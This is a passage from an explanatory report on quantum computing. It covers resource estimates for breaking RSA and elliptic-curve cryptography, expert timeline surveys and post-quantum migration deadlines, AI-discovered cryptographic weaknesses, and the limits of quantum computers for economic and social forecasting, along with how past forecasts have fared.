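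On the same cat qubits, a simple repetition code would need 49,649 qubits, so the denser code accounts for a factor of 2.2. The rest of the drop from Gidney's estimate of a million qubits, a factor of about 20, comes mainly from the assumed hardware, which nobody has built. Algorithms and codes have reduced the number of qubits needed about 44-fold since 2019.

Better algorithms alone have reduced the number of logical operations needed to break elliptic-curve cryptography. *Quantum Horizon* (2026) reports a 2,600-fold reduction, from 2.3 × 10^11 Toffoli gates in 2017 to 90 million in Google's paper. Google kept its circuits secret and published only a cryptographic proof that they have the stated properties. By June, other researchers had published a design for the central step that requires comparable resources.

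### What experts expect

Every year, Michele Mosca and Marco Piani of evolutionQ, a Canadian company specialising in post-quantum security, survey experts for the Global Risk Institute on when they expect a *cryptographically relevant* quantum computer. A Nokia manager quoted in SecurityWeek describes this as a machine that can break RSA-2048 in 24 hours. The 26 experts surveyed for *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025* expected such a machine sooner than earlier panels had.

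| Edition | Average chance within 5 years | Average chance within 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | up to 11% | up to 31% |
| 2024 | up to 14% | 19% to 34% |
| 2025, published in March 2026 | no comparable figure | 28% to 49% |

The experts choose from a set of probability ranges. Mosca and Piani (2024) explain in *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024 Executive Summary* that the higher average uses the upper ends of the chosen ranges, while the lower average reflects a pessimistic reading of the same answers. The gap between the two averages, 28% and 49%, therefore comes from the width of the ranges and does not measure how much the experts disagree.

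They disagree considerably. Yellow's *Breaking Bitcoin Encryption Now 49% Likely Within 10 Years* reports that half of them put the ten-year chance at roughly 50% or more, and six put it above 70%. Eighteen of the 26 gave at least even odds within 15 years.

The three-point rise from 2023 to 2024 could be because each edition's forecast extends a year further ahead. The 15-point rise in the latest edition, which followed Gidney's 2025 estimate, is too large for that to explain. But with only 26 respondents, the average can shift by several points if a few people change their minds or a few new participants join.

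The experts were asked when a quantum computer would be able to break a key within 24 hours. The smallest machines in the estimates take days or weeks per key, so they would not count. Pappalardo and colleagues estimate that a faster machine, with about 611,000 cat qubits, would break RSA-2048 in 75 minutes. A slow machine could still decrypt valuable old messages one key at a time, so the first real damage could come before any machine meets the 24-hour limit.

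### Stored traffic and the replacement

An attacker can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once a suitable quantum computer exists. The NSA, the US agency responsible for codebreaking and protecting classified systems, says adversaries are already recording traffic. Under Mosca's rule, as summarised by Whizcore, some data will be exposed if the years it must stay secret plus the years needed to migrate to new encryption exceed the years until such a computer arrives. For example, a hospital that finishes migrating in 2030 and has to protect its records for 20 years needs the old encryption to last until 2050. Most of the surveyed experts give at least even odds that the old encryption will fail by about 2040.

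The remedy is *post-quantum cryptography*, which runs on ordinary computers but relies on problems that Shor's algorithm does not solve. The US standards institute NIST published its first post-quantum standards in 2024. The main ones use *lattices*, regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions, where finding the point closest to a given position is hard.

*Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) lists the deadlines in a US executive order from June 2026. The most important federal systems must use post-quantum methods to agree on keys by 2030 and to sign data by 2031, and agencies have until 2035 to finish. Key agreement comes first because attackers can record traffic now and decrypt it later, but they can't forge signatures until they have a working quantum computer. The final deadline falls about ten years after the latest survey, so the experts' average estimates imply a 28% to 49% chance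 that such a machine will arrive before then.

Many organisations are far from finishing the migration. Even Anthropic and OpenAI had planned to finish theirs only in several years' time. Changing the software on a website is comparatively easy. The NSA is more worried about devices that check the signature on their own firmware, because the algorithm for this may be impossible to change after purchase, in which case owners would have to replace the hardware.

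### Weaknesses found by AI

AI models have begun to find new attacks that need no quantum computer. According to *AI and Crypto, Friends and Foes* (Birch, 2026), Anthropic reported in July 2026 that its Claude Mythos Preview model had found a weakness in HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, after working largely on its own for about 60 hours. For the smallest test version, the attack reduced the work of recovering a key from about 2^64 operations to 2^38. Experts had reviewed HAWK for two years without noticing the weakness. Its designers confirmed the result and withdrew the scheme from NIST's selection process.

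The first results on RSA concerned keys that were already considered too short. In September, an Anthropic researcher used Claude and idle graphics processors to factor RSA-896, an 896-bit challenge number. *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026) explains that 2,048-bit keys remained out of reach. In November, Google DeepMind's AI agents, working with cryptographers, found two ways to make attacks on 1,024-bit RSA easier, one for forging signatures and the other for factoring keys. *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that keys of 2,048 bits or more are still secure.

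On 30 November, Anthropic published a theoretical attack on lattice cryptography. Outside cryptographers found no threat to systems in use, but Anthropic said the result lowered its long-term confidence in the type of lattice it had studied.

Two days later, the NSA, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the White House cyber office announced that AI companies had privately disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptography currently in use". They saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told the owners of classified systems to speed up their migration at once. On 5 December, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI confirmed in a joint statement that their researchers had separately found mathematical weaknesses while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. Both companies withheld their methods and moved their own migration deadlines to the first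 half of 2027.

Neither the companies nor the government has named the affected algorithms. *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects the public guesses, including several that 256-bit elliptic curves are affected, but none is confirmed. Cryptographers may also call an algorithm "broken" when an attack on it is faster than expected but still impractical.

Tangermann (2026) reported in *Rumors of an Apocalyptic Cryptography Vulnerability at a Top AI Lab* that Germany's cybersecurity agency had already spent part of the week examining a claim that someone had broken RSA-2048. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) describes how Bitcoin fell sharply and cybersecurity shares rose sharply while investors tried to work out what the warnings meant.

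These discoveries make the case for migrating stronger than it would be from the expert survey alone. The experts estimated only when a quantum computer will break RSA, so their percentages leave out the chance that a classical attack breaks it first. NIST has announced that it will soon bring forward the dates for retiring the old methods.

HAWK's withdrawal is also a reason for caution about the replacements, which have been tested for less time than RSA. For the transition, Pappalardo and colleagues recommend *hybrid* schemes, which combine an old and a new method so that an attacker has to break both. This protects against a flaw in the new method only as long as the old one remains unbroken. In *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, Otto (2026) concludes that the ability to replace any algorithm quickly is a better measure of readiness than trust in a particular one.

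### Who will have the machine, and who will be ready

Although the algorithm is known, it is hard to predict who will run it first. Companies publish their roadmaps, but a government could build a machine in secret, and this becomes easier as the number of qubits needed falls. The new classical attacks could spread even faster because they need no special hardware.

The first owner of a quantum computer that can break encryption could prove it by publishing the factors of a well-known challenge number, which anyone can check by multiplying them. An intelligence agency would have good reason to keep its success secret, since its targets would change their encryption if they knew. Decrypting a recorded message leaves no trace on the sender's or receiver's computer. The AI companies reported their findings to the government first and have not disclosed exactly when they made them. Soghoian asks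 whether the NSA already knew of the same weaknesses, a question only people with access to classified information can answer.

The damage will also depend on who is still using the old methods by then. Pappalardo and colleagues cite a 2015 scan in which 8.4% of the million most popular web domains still accepted 512-bit "export grade" keys, a type deliberately weakened to comply with US export rules of the 1990s.

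## Whether quantum computers could predict society

Quantum computers could shorten some calculations, but computing power rarely limits forecasts of economies or politics. These forecasts more often fail because the forecaster lacks data, small differences grow into large ones, or people react to the forecast. Some researchers still expect quantum computers to make such forecasting easier.

### Mild and strong claims

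In Pew Research Center's 2021 collection of expert views, *Could a quantum leap someday aid ethical AI?*, Jamais Cascio of the Institute for the Future wrote that quantum computing "may enhance the capacity of systems to evaluate best long-term outcomes". He said this would depend on whether quantum computers can readily examine many possible answers. If they can't, he expected them to be no better or worse than conventional systems. Quantum computers meet his condition only for problems where interference can single out a good answer.

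Mugel, Lizaso and Orús (2020), in *Use Cases of Quantum Optimization for Finance*, make a much stronger claim about financial crashes. In their model, institutions own shares in one another, and any institution whose value falls below a critical level suffers an extra loss that can cause others to lose value too. They write that calculating the effect of one disturbance on 20 institutions would take a classical computer longer than the age of the universe, but that quantum computing "could tackle these types of problems efficiently".

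Their own equation suggests otherwise. Once a program assumes which institutions fail, it can use the equation to calculate every institution's value directly and check whether the assumption was right. Twenty institutions have 2^20 possible combinations of failures, or about a million. Each check takes about 400 multiplications, so a laptop can run all the checks in about a second.

Analyzing larger networks, or searching for the most damaging disturbance, can be much harder. *Forecasting financial crashes with quantum computing* (2018), an earlier paper by the same three researchers, classes crash forecasting as *NP-hard*, which means no known method, classical or quantum, is fast on every large case. The paper also mentions that privacy prevents anyone from seeing the whole network. Analysts therefore have to reconstruct it from partial information, and a faster computer would not supply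 the missing data.

### Averaging over many futures

The World Economic Forum headline *New quantum device can "generate all possible futures"* (2019) suggested another way to forecast. A quantum computer can estimate an average over the futures it holds in superposition in fewer steps than a classical computer, but it cannot read out all of those futures.

Banks usually estimate such averages by *Monte Carlo simulation*, generating random scenarios and averaging the results. With N scenarios, the error is about σ/√N, where σ is the standard deviation of the results, so halving the error takes four times as many scenarios. *Improved maximum-likelihood quantum amplitude estimation* (2022) credits Montanaro with showing that *quantum Monte Carlo estimation* reduces the error to about σ/N, so halving it takes only twice as many uses of the scenario circuit.

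Suppose a bank wants to know the probability that it will lose more than $100 million next year:

1. The quantum computer prepares a superposition in which each scenario's squared amplitude equals its probability.
2. It calculates the loss in every branch and sets an extra qubit to 1 wherever the loss exceeds the limit. Measuring that qubit now would be no better than drawing a random scenario.
3. It runs j rounds of Grover's algorithm with the large losses as the marked items. The chance of reading 1 becomes sin²((2j+1)θ), where sin²θ is the probability the bank wants.
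4. It repeats this for several values of j and works out θ from the results.

After three rounds, the chance of reading 1 is 41.6% if the true probability is 1% and 45.0% if it is 1.1%, so the gap has grown from 0.1 percentage points to 3.4. A classical simulation needs about 9,900 scenarios to bring its standard error down to the original gap. The quantum computer needs about 210 runs to bring its standard error down to the wider gap. Each run uses the scenario circuit seven times, for a total of about 1,500 uses. The quantum computer's advantage grows as the required precision increases. Estimating the 1% probability to within 0.01 percentage points takes about a million classical scenarios or, ignoring constant factors, a thousand uses of the scenario circuit.

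The overhead more than cancels this saving. At the factor of 10^13 that Gundlach and colleagues estimate, a thousand quantum uses require as many computing resources as 10^16 classical scenarios, ten billion times as many scenarios as the bank needs. The two methods require equal resources at an error of σ/10^13, and no bank knows the inputs to its model nearly that precisely.

### Estimates for real contracts

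Woerner and Egger (2018), in *Quantum Risk Analysis*, ran a toy version of such a calculation on an IBM quantum computer, estimating the risk that rising interest rates pose to a single government bond. Chakrabarti, Krishnakumar and colleagues (2020), in *A Threshold for Quantum Advantage in Derivative Pricing*, estimated what a useful case would require. The team, mostly from Goldman Sachs and IBM, chose a contract whose payout depends on the prices of three assets on 20 dates. Pricing it would take 8,000 logical qubits and 54 million sequential layers of T gates. The team wanted an answer within about a second, but at the 10,000 layers per second that hardware designers were then aiming for, the calculation would take an hour and a half.

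The target error was 0.2% of the range between the smallest and largest payout. A number confined to a range has a standard deviation of at most half that range, so a classical simulation needs no more than (0.5/0.002)² = 62,500 price paths for the same accuracy, which a laptop can simulate in about a second. Banks spend heavily on these calculations because they repeat them for many contracts and market conditions, but *A Structured Survey of Quantum Computing for the Financial Industry* (2022) points out that Monte Carlo simulations are easy to split among many processors.

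Later work reduced the number of qubits more than the running time. *Quantum algorithms* (2023), a survey of applications, cites an improved version that needs 4,700 logical qubits and 45 million layers. In *Reducing the arithmetic cost of quantum derivative pricing with language-model circuit design*, Sharma and Lau (2026) used AI to cut the computing resources needed for the payout calculation by a factor of 2.4 to 5.5 compared with good existing circuits. Their figures exclude loading the scenarios and estimating the average.

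A study led by the Singaporean bank DBS describes a method that needs fewer qubits but is much less precise. In *Quantum Counterparty Credit Risk*, Jha, Oentaryo and colleagues (2026) consider how much a bank could lose if the other party to a currency contract defaults. They estimate that calculating this for a 52-week contract would take about 300 logical qubits and 10^8 layers of gates. However, they allow an error of 5% of the payout range, which about 660 classical samples would achieve with the same 99% confidence. When they tested a two-week version on classical simulators, most results were within 8% of those from classical methods. The error came mainly from the coarse grid of exchange rates that fitted on the qubits.

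### Chaos

Simulating more scenarios does not help if every scenario drifts away from reality. In a *chaotic* system, a small difference at the start grows roughly like e^(λt), where t is time and λ is the *Lyapunov exponent*. Suppose the errors in an economic model doubled every month. A starting error of 0.1% would reach 100% after ten months. Measuring the starting conditions a thousand times more accurately would extend the forecast by ten months. A faster computer using the same measurements would not extend it. Turchin notes in *Psychohistory and Cliodynamics* that Isaac Asimov invented his fictional science of predicting history before the discovery of mathematical chaos.

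Quantum computers have an additional difficulty with chaos, because their operations cannot push two nearly identical states apart. *Limitations for Quantum Algorithms to Solve Turbulent and Chaotic Systems* (Lewis, Eidenbenz and colleagues, 2023) derives a limit from this. Any procedure needs on the order of 1/ε copies of two starting states with overlap 1 − ε to tell them apart, but a chaotic system would make them clearly different within a time proportional to log(1/ε). If a quantum computer could simulate that evolution from a few copies, it could also distinguish the states with a few copies, which is impossible. The number of copies must therefore grow exponentially with the simulated time. It roughly quadruples each time the errors double, so 20 doublings raise it about a trillionfold.

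By contrast, the running time of an ordinary classical simulation grows in proportion to the simulated time, although the simulation's errors grow too. The quantum method can store N variables in about log N qubits, but chaos can cancel this advantage.

The limit applies only to algorithms that output a quantum state encoding the whole solution, and Lewis and colleagues note that computing an average property, such as the bulk speed of a fluid, may not require such a state. *A Quantum Path to Partial Differential Equations* (2026) adds that the proof depends on how the algorithm receives its starting state, so it does not cover every method that starts from known classical data. For turbulence, *Quantum lower bounds for simulating fluid dynamics* (2026) objects that nobody can calculate the Lyapunov exponent of a fluid flow analytically.

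Bravyi, Manson-Sawko and colleagues (2025), in *Quantum simulation of a noisy classical nonlinear dynamics*, give a quantum algorithm that estimates averages in noisy, strongly nonlinear systems, where effects are not proportional to their causes. Its running time grows only polynomially with the simulated time and with log N, where N is the number of variables, but exponentially as the starting conditions become more precise. The algorithm may therefore suit social forecasting, where starting conditions are always vague, better than engineering. It is still unknown whether efficient quantum algorithms exist for practical, strongly nonlinear equations in general, according to *Quantum algorithms for stochastic nonlinear differential equations* (2026).

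Even when the equations are known, quantum computers may reduce the work only modestly. *An end-to-end quantum algorithm for nonlinear fluid dynamics with bounded quantum advantage* (2025) finds that the number of steps for simulating a three-dimensional flow could fall at best from Re^3 to Re^2.25, where the Reynolds number Re indicates how turbulent the flow is. At Re = 10^6, this is a reduction by a factor of about 32,000, far less than the overhead. Economists and political scientists have no equations as reliable as those for fluids.

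### How well data predict people's lives

The sociologist Matthew Salganik and colleagues tested how well social data can predict life outcomes in the Fragile Families Challenge, which they ran in 2017 and reported on in 2020. The data came from a survey that had followed more than 4,200 American families since a child's birth. Entrants received thousands of variables collected between the child's birth and age nine and had to predict six outcomes at age 15.

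The score was *R²*, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for guessing the average for everyone. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025) reports that the best scores among the 160 submissions were 0.23 for material hardship, 0.19 for school grades and 0.03 for whether a parent lost a job. A score of 0.23 means the typical error was 12% smaller than from guessing the average. The best submissions were only slightly better than a linear model with four variables chosen by an expert.

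Cantrell, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Models Trained on a Longitudinal Survey Dataset*, extended the test to 484 outcomes from the same survey. They used more than 15,000 features and trained up to 15,160 models per outcome:

| Outcome or group | R² of the chosen model |
|---|---|
| Parents married to each other | 0.63 |
| Teenager's height | 0.62 |
| Household income | 0.53 |
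| Median of the most predictable tenth | 0.35 |
| Median of combined measures, such as a hardship scale | 0.06 |
| Median of all 484 outcomes | 0.03 |

For 31% of outcomes, the chosen model did no better than predicting the average. The median gain over a model with a single feature was 0.01. The chosen model predicted height well, but sex and height at age nine predicted it almost as well. One full run over all outcomes and models took 959 hours of computing, or about four days on parallel machines, so a lack of computing power does not explain the low scores.

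Newer AI might do better. *LifeSentence* (2026) adapts a large language model to predict events in people's lives from written descriptions of their past. An earlier system, life2vec, learned from the records of six million Danes and found useful signals about mortality and other outcomes. But Cantrell and colleagues did not test such methods, and they say it is an open question how well the methods would perform on this survey.

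Better data may matter more than better models. Cantrell and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which a small survey predicted births and adoptions better than a large government register, mainly because the survey had asked people whether they wanted children. *Predictability of Complex Systems* (2025) attributes part of the low scores to chance events between the last measurement and the outcome. Lundberg, Brown-Weinstock and colleagues interviewed 40 of the families and concluded in *The origins of unpredictability in life trajectory prediction tasks* (2023) that researchers should often expect unpredictability even with large data sets and complex algorithms.

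Some forecasts about whole societies are easier because individual accidents partly cancel out, but errors that many people share do not. Henderson, Novak and Cook (2018), in *Leveraging Adiabatic Quantum Computation for Election Forecasting*, modelled the 2016 US presidential election on a D-Wave annealer. The machine drew sample elections for 49 states from a model based on poll averages and 11 past elections. If the polls underestimated one candidate everywhere, the samples would too. More sampling could not reveal the size of such a national polling error, so the team assumed 25 possible sizes and averaged the results.

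*Forecasting Election Polls with Spin Systems* (2020) calls election forecasting "a very promising application of quantum computing", but leaves tests against past elections to future work.

Aaronson's *The quantum computer that knows all* (2020) discusses a television series about a quantum computer that can reconstruct the past and predict the future, an idea he calls "fascinating to explore, but also false". To foresee the pandemic six months earlier, he writes, the machine would have needed the exact genetic sequence of every virus in every bat in Wuhan, an extreme example of missing data.

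### When people react to the forecast

An accurate forecast can become wrong once people know about it. Asimov's fictional forecasters had to keep their predictions secret for this reason, according to an essay in Philosophy News. According to The Quantum Record's *Who Is Pulling the Strings?*, opinion polls can similarly change voting intentions and turnout.

Forecasters can sometimes allow for people's reactions to a forecast. Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of failing if nobody publishes a forecast, and each percentage point in a published forecast adds half a point because worried customers withdraw money. A forecast of 10% would raise the true chance to 15%, but a forecast of 20% would raise it to 20% and so be correct. To find that number, the forecaster needs data on how strongly customers react.

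Sometimes no published forecast can be correct, even if a quantum computer makes it. If every driver avoids a road when an app predicts a traffic jam and takes it when the app predicts none, either prediction will be wrong.

### Where a quantum computer could help

| Forecast | What limits it most | Possible help from a quantum computer |
|---|---|---|
| Price or risk of a contract under an agreed model | Computing power | Fewer samples, if the overhead falls enormously |
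| Losses spreading between banks | Private data and customers' reactions | Little while the network is unknown |
| An election | Shared polling errors and late changes of mind | Little |
| One person's life | Unrecorded circumstances and chance events | Little |
| Politics or the economy decades ahead | Small events with large effects, and no reliable equations | At most, better averages within an assumed model |
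| Properties of a new material | Computing power, for strongly quantum materials | Potentially large |

The last row is the most promising because the system is quantum. Quantum Frontiers' *Can AI Predict the Quantum Universe?* (2025) argues that no classical algorithm, including AI, can predict some engineered quantum systems, and that the same might be true of some natural ones. Better predictions of materials could indirectly improve some economic forecasts. For example, a quantum computer might show whether a proposed battery material can store enough energy, which would help an analyst estimate the future price of electric cars. The analyst would still have to guess how quickly factories would adopt the material and whether people would buy the cars.

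## Why forecasts of the social consequences are uncertain

A forecast of what quantum computing will do to society combines predictions about hardware, algorithms, prices and people's behaviour. Modest disagreements about each one multiply into a very large disagreement about the result. Past forecasts do not suggest a simple correction, because they erred in opposite directions. Consultants expected quantum computers to create value sooner than they did, while most forecasters expected AI to improve more slowly than it did.

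### A chain of conditions

Consider the forecast that quantum computing will make AI much more capable by 2040 and so change how most people work. Five things have to happen first:

1. Someone builds a machine that is large and reliable enough.
2. Someone finds an algorithm that makes the machine useful for AI.
3. No classical method does the job equally well.
4. Enough organisations can afford access.
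5. They adopt the technology on a large scale.

The response of institutions, such as regulators, courts and employers, is a sixth link. It largely determines whether the change does harm or good.

If the first five links are independent, the probability of all five is their product. A sceptic who gives each link a probability of 20% gets 0.03% for all five, while an optimist who gives each link 80% gets 33%. A fourfold difference on each link becomes a difference of about 1,000 times in the result.

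The links are correlated. Suppose the whole field has an even chance of doing well, and each link has an 80% chance of success if it does and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Each link then has a 50% chance overall, and multiplying five of these gives 3%. But the chance that all five succeed is 33% if the field does well and 0.03% if it doesn't, which averages to about 16%. If the five links always succeeded or failed together, it would be 50%. A forecaster who multiplies the separate probabilities can therefore be far too pessimistic.

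The same development can also make one link more likely and another less likely. AI helps engineers build quantum computers, but it also improves the classical methods that compete with them. Suppose fast AI progress gives an 80% chance of a working quantum computer and a 20% chance that no classical method rivals it, while slow progress swaps these probabilities. If fast and slow progress are equally likely, each link again has a probability of 0.5, but both hold in only 16% of cases, compared with 25% if the links were independent.

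Some consequences depend on fewer developments than others. The algorithm for codebreaking already exists, and one owner of a suitable quantum computer could do damage even if nobody else bought one. Forecasts of codebreaking therefore depend mainly on when such a machine is built and how quickly organisations replace their encryption.

### Where the surprises come from

New quantum algorithms can appear suddenly, even after a slow decade. In a 2024 update of their market forecast for the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), Bobier, Langione and colleagues wrote that most significant quantum algorithms dated from the 1980s to the 2010s and that the past ten years had brought little progress. In 2025, Gidney cut the number of qubits needed to break RSA by a factor of 20, and quantum oracle sketching followed in 2026.

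Classical methods also catch up without warning, as Tang's recommendation algorithm did in 2018 and the replies to IBM did in 2026. Bobier and colleagues admitted that classical competition had been fiercer than they expected, particularly from AI in the sciences. They still expect quantum computers to win on the hardest chemistry problems, because AI is less accurate on problems unlike its training data, and there may be around 10^50 possible large molecules. How much this advantage matters depends on the accuracy customers need. A drug company that only wants to choose ten candidates for laboratory tests may need only an approximate answer.

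AI now affects the pace of progress in both quantum and classical computing. In 2026, AI agents reduced the resources needed for one quantum simulation almost 12-fold, but AI systems also found classical algorithms and attacks on encryption that experts had not expected. On balance, AI could make a quantum computer more valuable for one application and less valuable for another.

### Eighteen months of AI forecasts

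Forecasters can all be wrong in the same direction. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of progress with forecasts by himself and others:

| Subject | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
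| Length of software tasks that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | Reached in April 2026 |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026 |
| Effects on GDP and employment | No large effects yet (most forecasters) | No large effects yet |

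Todd's two test forecasts were higher than most. The general public and *superforecasters*, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months typically took six to 18 months.

Todd gives two reasons for his errors. AI progress had sped up in 2024, and he did not know whether the faster trend would last, so he often chose a value halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread low test scores. AI progress was following a curve on which a rise from 2% to 4% is as large a step as one from 10% to 20%, so a score that seems to be rising slowly can soon rise quickly.

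Asking more people does not remove an error that all of them share. Suppose 100 forecasters each have an independent error of about 10 percentage points, plus a shared error of 20 points. Averaging their forecasts reduces the independent error to about one point but leaves the shared error at 20.

Some groups forecast AI progress fairly well. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports a median forecast of 40% for FrontierMath at the end of 2025, and the result was 40.7%. For OSWorld, a test of simple computer use, the forecast was 60% and the result was 72.6%. The largest miss was on the cybersecurity test Cybench, where the forecast was 20 points too low. The State of AI Report makes year-ahead predictions on a wider range of AI topics and grades them itself. It counts 33 of its 69 forecasts as hits, 13 as partial hits and 23 as misses.

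In Todd's comparison, AI capabilities grew much faster than expected, yet the economy as a whole changed about as little as most forecasters had predicted (last row). A quantum computer that arrives early could likewise take years to affect most people.

### What experts told Pew in 2020

The opinion survey on quantum computing and ethical AI that Pew published in 2021 is old enough for a first check. Pew Research Center's *About this canvassing of experts* (2021) explains that Pew and Elon University invited more than 10,000 people and received answers from 602. Of these, 551 answered the question of how likely quantum computing was to help create ethical AI systems over the next decade:

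| Answer | Share |
|---|---|
| Very likely | 17% |
| Somewhat likely | 32% |
| Somewhat unlikely | 27% |
| Very unlikely | 24% |

The two sides differed by only about ten people. Because the respondents volunteered, their answers do not represent experts in general. They also answered in the summer of 2020, almost a year before the results were published (Rainie, Anderson and Vogels, 2021, *Experts Doubt Ethical AI Design Will Be Broadly Adopted as the Norm*).

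The question also combined several links of the chain. A respondent could choose "unlikely" because the machines would come too late, because they would not help AI, or because faster computers do not settle what is ethical. The written answers are more useful, and Pew Research Center published some that are specific enough to compare with events:

| Respondent | Prediction in 2020 | Status in late 2026 |
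|---|---|---|
| Glenn Edens, Arizona State University | Commercial-scale quantum computing within five years would be a surprise, and it would miss the first wave of commercial AI | Correct |
| Charlie Kaufman, Dell EMC | AI does not need quantum computing and will gain most from graphics processors and other specialised chips | Correct so far |
| David Karger, MIT | By 2030, almost no chance of better machine learning and a small chance of a significant impact on cryptography | First part correct so far, second part depends on the definition of impact |
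| Michael Richardson, engineer | A quantum computer cheap enough for AI is very unlikely before 2030, and cheap AI chips will not lead to "the AI of science fiction" | First part correct so far, second part looks wrong |
| Philip Neches, California Institute of Technology trustee | Cost-effective quantum hardware by 2030 | Open |
| Jim Spohrer, IBM | Decades away from being practical, but important by 2040 | Open |

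Karger's prediction about cryptography shows that a technology can affect society before it exists. No quantum computer has broken a key in regular use, but the US government has already set deadlines for replacing its encryption in anticipation of one that could. Richardson was right about quantum computers but badly underestimated classical AI, so a good forecast about one part of the question is weak evidence of a person's judgement about another.

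The sceptics did well partly because few new technologies transform society within six years, so "not yet" is usually a safe forecast. Edens and Kaufman deserve more credit because they also named the technology that would succeed in the meantime. Sam Adams of RTI International expected quantum computers to simulate an entire economy faster than real time but gave no date, so no outcome could prove him wrong.

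### Market forecasts and their incentives

BCG's report *What Happens When ‘If’ Turns to ‘When’ in Quantum Computing?* (Bobier, Langione and colleagues, 2021) estimated that quantum computing could create $450 billion to $850 billion of value in the following 15 to 30 years. The first $5 billion to $10 billion could begin to arrive within three to five years if the technology grew as fast as the leading vendors promised. Several companies, including IBM and IonQ, were aiming for a million qubits as early as 2025, but one of IBM's most advanced machines of 2026 has 156. BCG made a stronger claim in its press release (2021) than in the report, promising "up to $850 billion in annual value by 2040".

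In their 2024 update, Bobier and colleagues acknowledge that the near-term part of the forecast had "proved optimistic". They lower the expected value before fault-tolerant machines to between $100 million and $500 million a year, which is at most a tenth of the earlier figure if that figure was also annual. They keep the long-term estimate of $450 billion to $850 billion because, they say, 90% of this value had always depended on better error correction, which was arriving sooner than expected. This argument is reasonable, and the error-correction results of 2026 support it. But it also means that the failure of the near-term forecast did not count against the much larger long-term one.

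Analysts disagree even about the current size of the quantum computing market. BCG puts it at about $550 million in 2025. TechCentral.ie's *Quantum computing is reaching a commercial turning point, study finds* (2026) cites a McKinsey figure of more than $1 billion for quantum computing companies' revenue that year. The industry association QED-C, in *State of the Global Quantum Industry 2026* (2026), estimates $1.4 billion and expects growth of about 30% a year. At that rate, the market would take more than three years to grow from the lowest estimate to the highest. The three organisations probably count different things, so it is hard to check a forecast's accuracy unless its publisher also commits to a method of counting.

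McKinsey's *Quantum Technology Monitor 2026* estimates that quantum computing could create "up to $2.7 trillion" of economic value by 2035. That is about three times BCG's upper figure for 2040, although the two may define value differently. "Up to" also makes the estimate compatible with any smaller amount, including almost nothing.

Consultancies have an interest in publishing large numbers because they sell advice to companies that want to prepare. McKinsey tells firms in its report that those who "act now" stand to gain a competitive edge. BCG took much of its 2021 timeline from the roadmaps of vendors, who need to attract investors, though it did publish its correction. The industry's own expectations are similarly biased. In the QED-C survey, 54% of respondents saw some chance of a "quantum winter" by 2031, in which research investment falls by more than 25% for a sustained period.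 Yet they were confident about their own companies' prospects, and none expected their revenue to fall in 2026.

Sceptical forecasts can also come from interested parties. According to BigDATAwire (2025), a year-long rally in quantum shares stopped abruptly in January 2025 after NVIDIA's chief executive, Jensen Huang, suggested that practical quantum computing might be 15 to 30 years away. NVIDIA sells the processors that quantum computers would have to beat, although it also works with quantum companies. Lower share prices make it harder for those companies to raise money, so a prominent sceptical forecast can slow progress.

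### Can anyone predict the effects of a discovery?

The philosopher Karl Popper thought that some of this uncertainty was unavoidable. In *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957), he argued that the growth of knowledge strongly influences history, and that nobody can predict scientifically what people will know in the future. Anyone who could fully describe a future discovery would already have made it. Nobody can therefore predict the parts of history that depend on new knowledge. Popper still accepted social forecasts of what will happen under stated conditions.

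His argument applies most directly to the second and third links. A forecaster could not predict exactly which quantum algorithm will transform AI, or which classical method will match it, without inventing it. But forecasters can sometimes predict the pace of discovery without knowing what will be discovered. Someone who had extended the faster trend in AI test scores after 2024 would have beaten most experts, without knowing which training methods developers would find.

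David Collingridge described a related problem for governments in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody can foresee its harmful effects well enough to know what to change. By the time the effects are obvious, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it has become slow and expensive.

Shor's algorithm revealed the danger that quantum computers pose to encryption in the 1990s, decades before anyone could build a suitable machine. Replacing the old encryption methods is still slow because nearly every computer network uses them. For quantum AI, the greater difficulty is predicting the effects, since the algorithms that would determine them do not exist.

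Forecasters can still set limits on some consequences. A consequence that requires several events can't be more likely than the least likely of them, even if the events are correlated. If cheap access to quantum computing by 2035 has a probability of 5%, then any consequence that requires it by 2035 has a probability of at most 5%. Mathematics also limits the size of some effects, such as the speedups from quantum search and from multiplying full matrices.

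Limits based on the best known method are weaker because someone may find a better one, as happened after Google's 2019 estimate of 10,000 years. The overhead of 10^13 that Gundlach and colleagues estimated also depends on particular hardware, so engineers can reduce it.

### Expectations of harm and of benefit

In the University of Michigan policy brief *Understanding Quantum Computing and Its Policy Implications*, Rashid (2026) expects quantum computing to worsen harms that AI already causes. Faster training would spread errors from biased data to more decisions in areas such as health care and criminal justice. Faster processing would let governments analyse surveillance data in real time. It would also help people produce false information on a larger scale. The benefits would go mainly to wealthy institutions and technology giants.

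Ilyas Khan, then head of Cambridge Quantum Computing, was more hopeful in Scientific American's *Will Quantum Computers Truly Serve Humanity?* He expected quantum computing to have a larger impact than an industrial revolution, with better drugs, vaccines and batteries, and more powerful AI. He had a commercial interest in this view. But he also warned that a small elite might control the technology, and he expected the medical benefits once effective quantum computers were "universally available".

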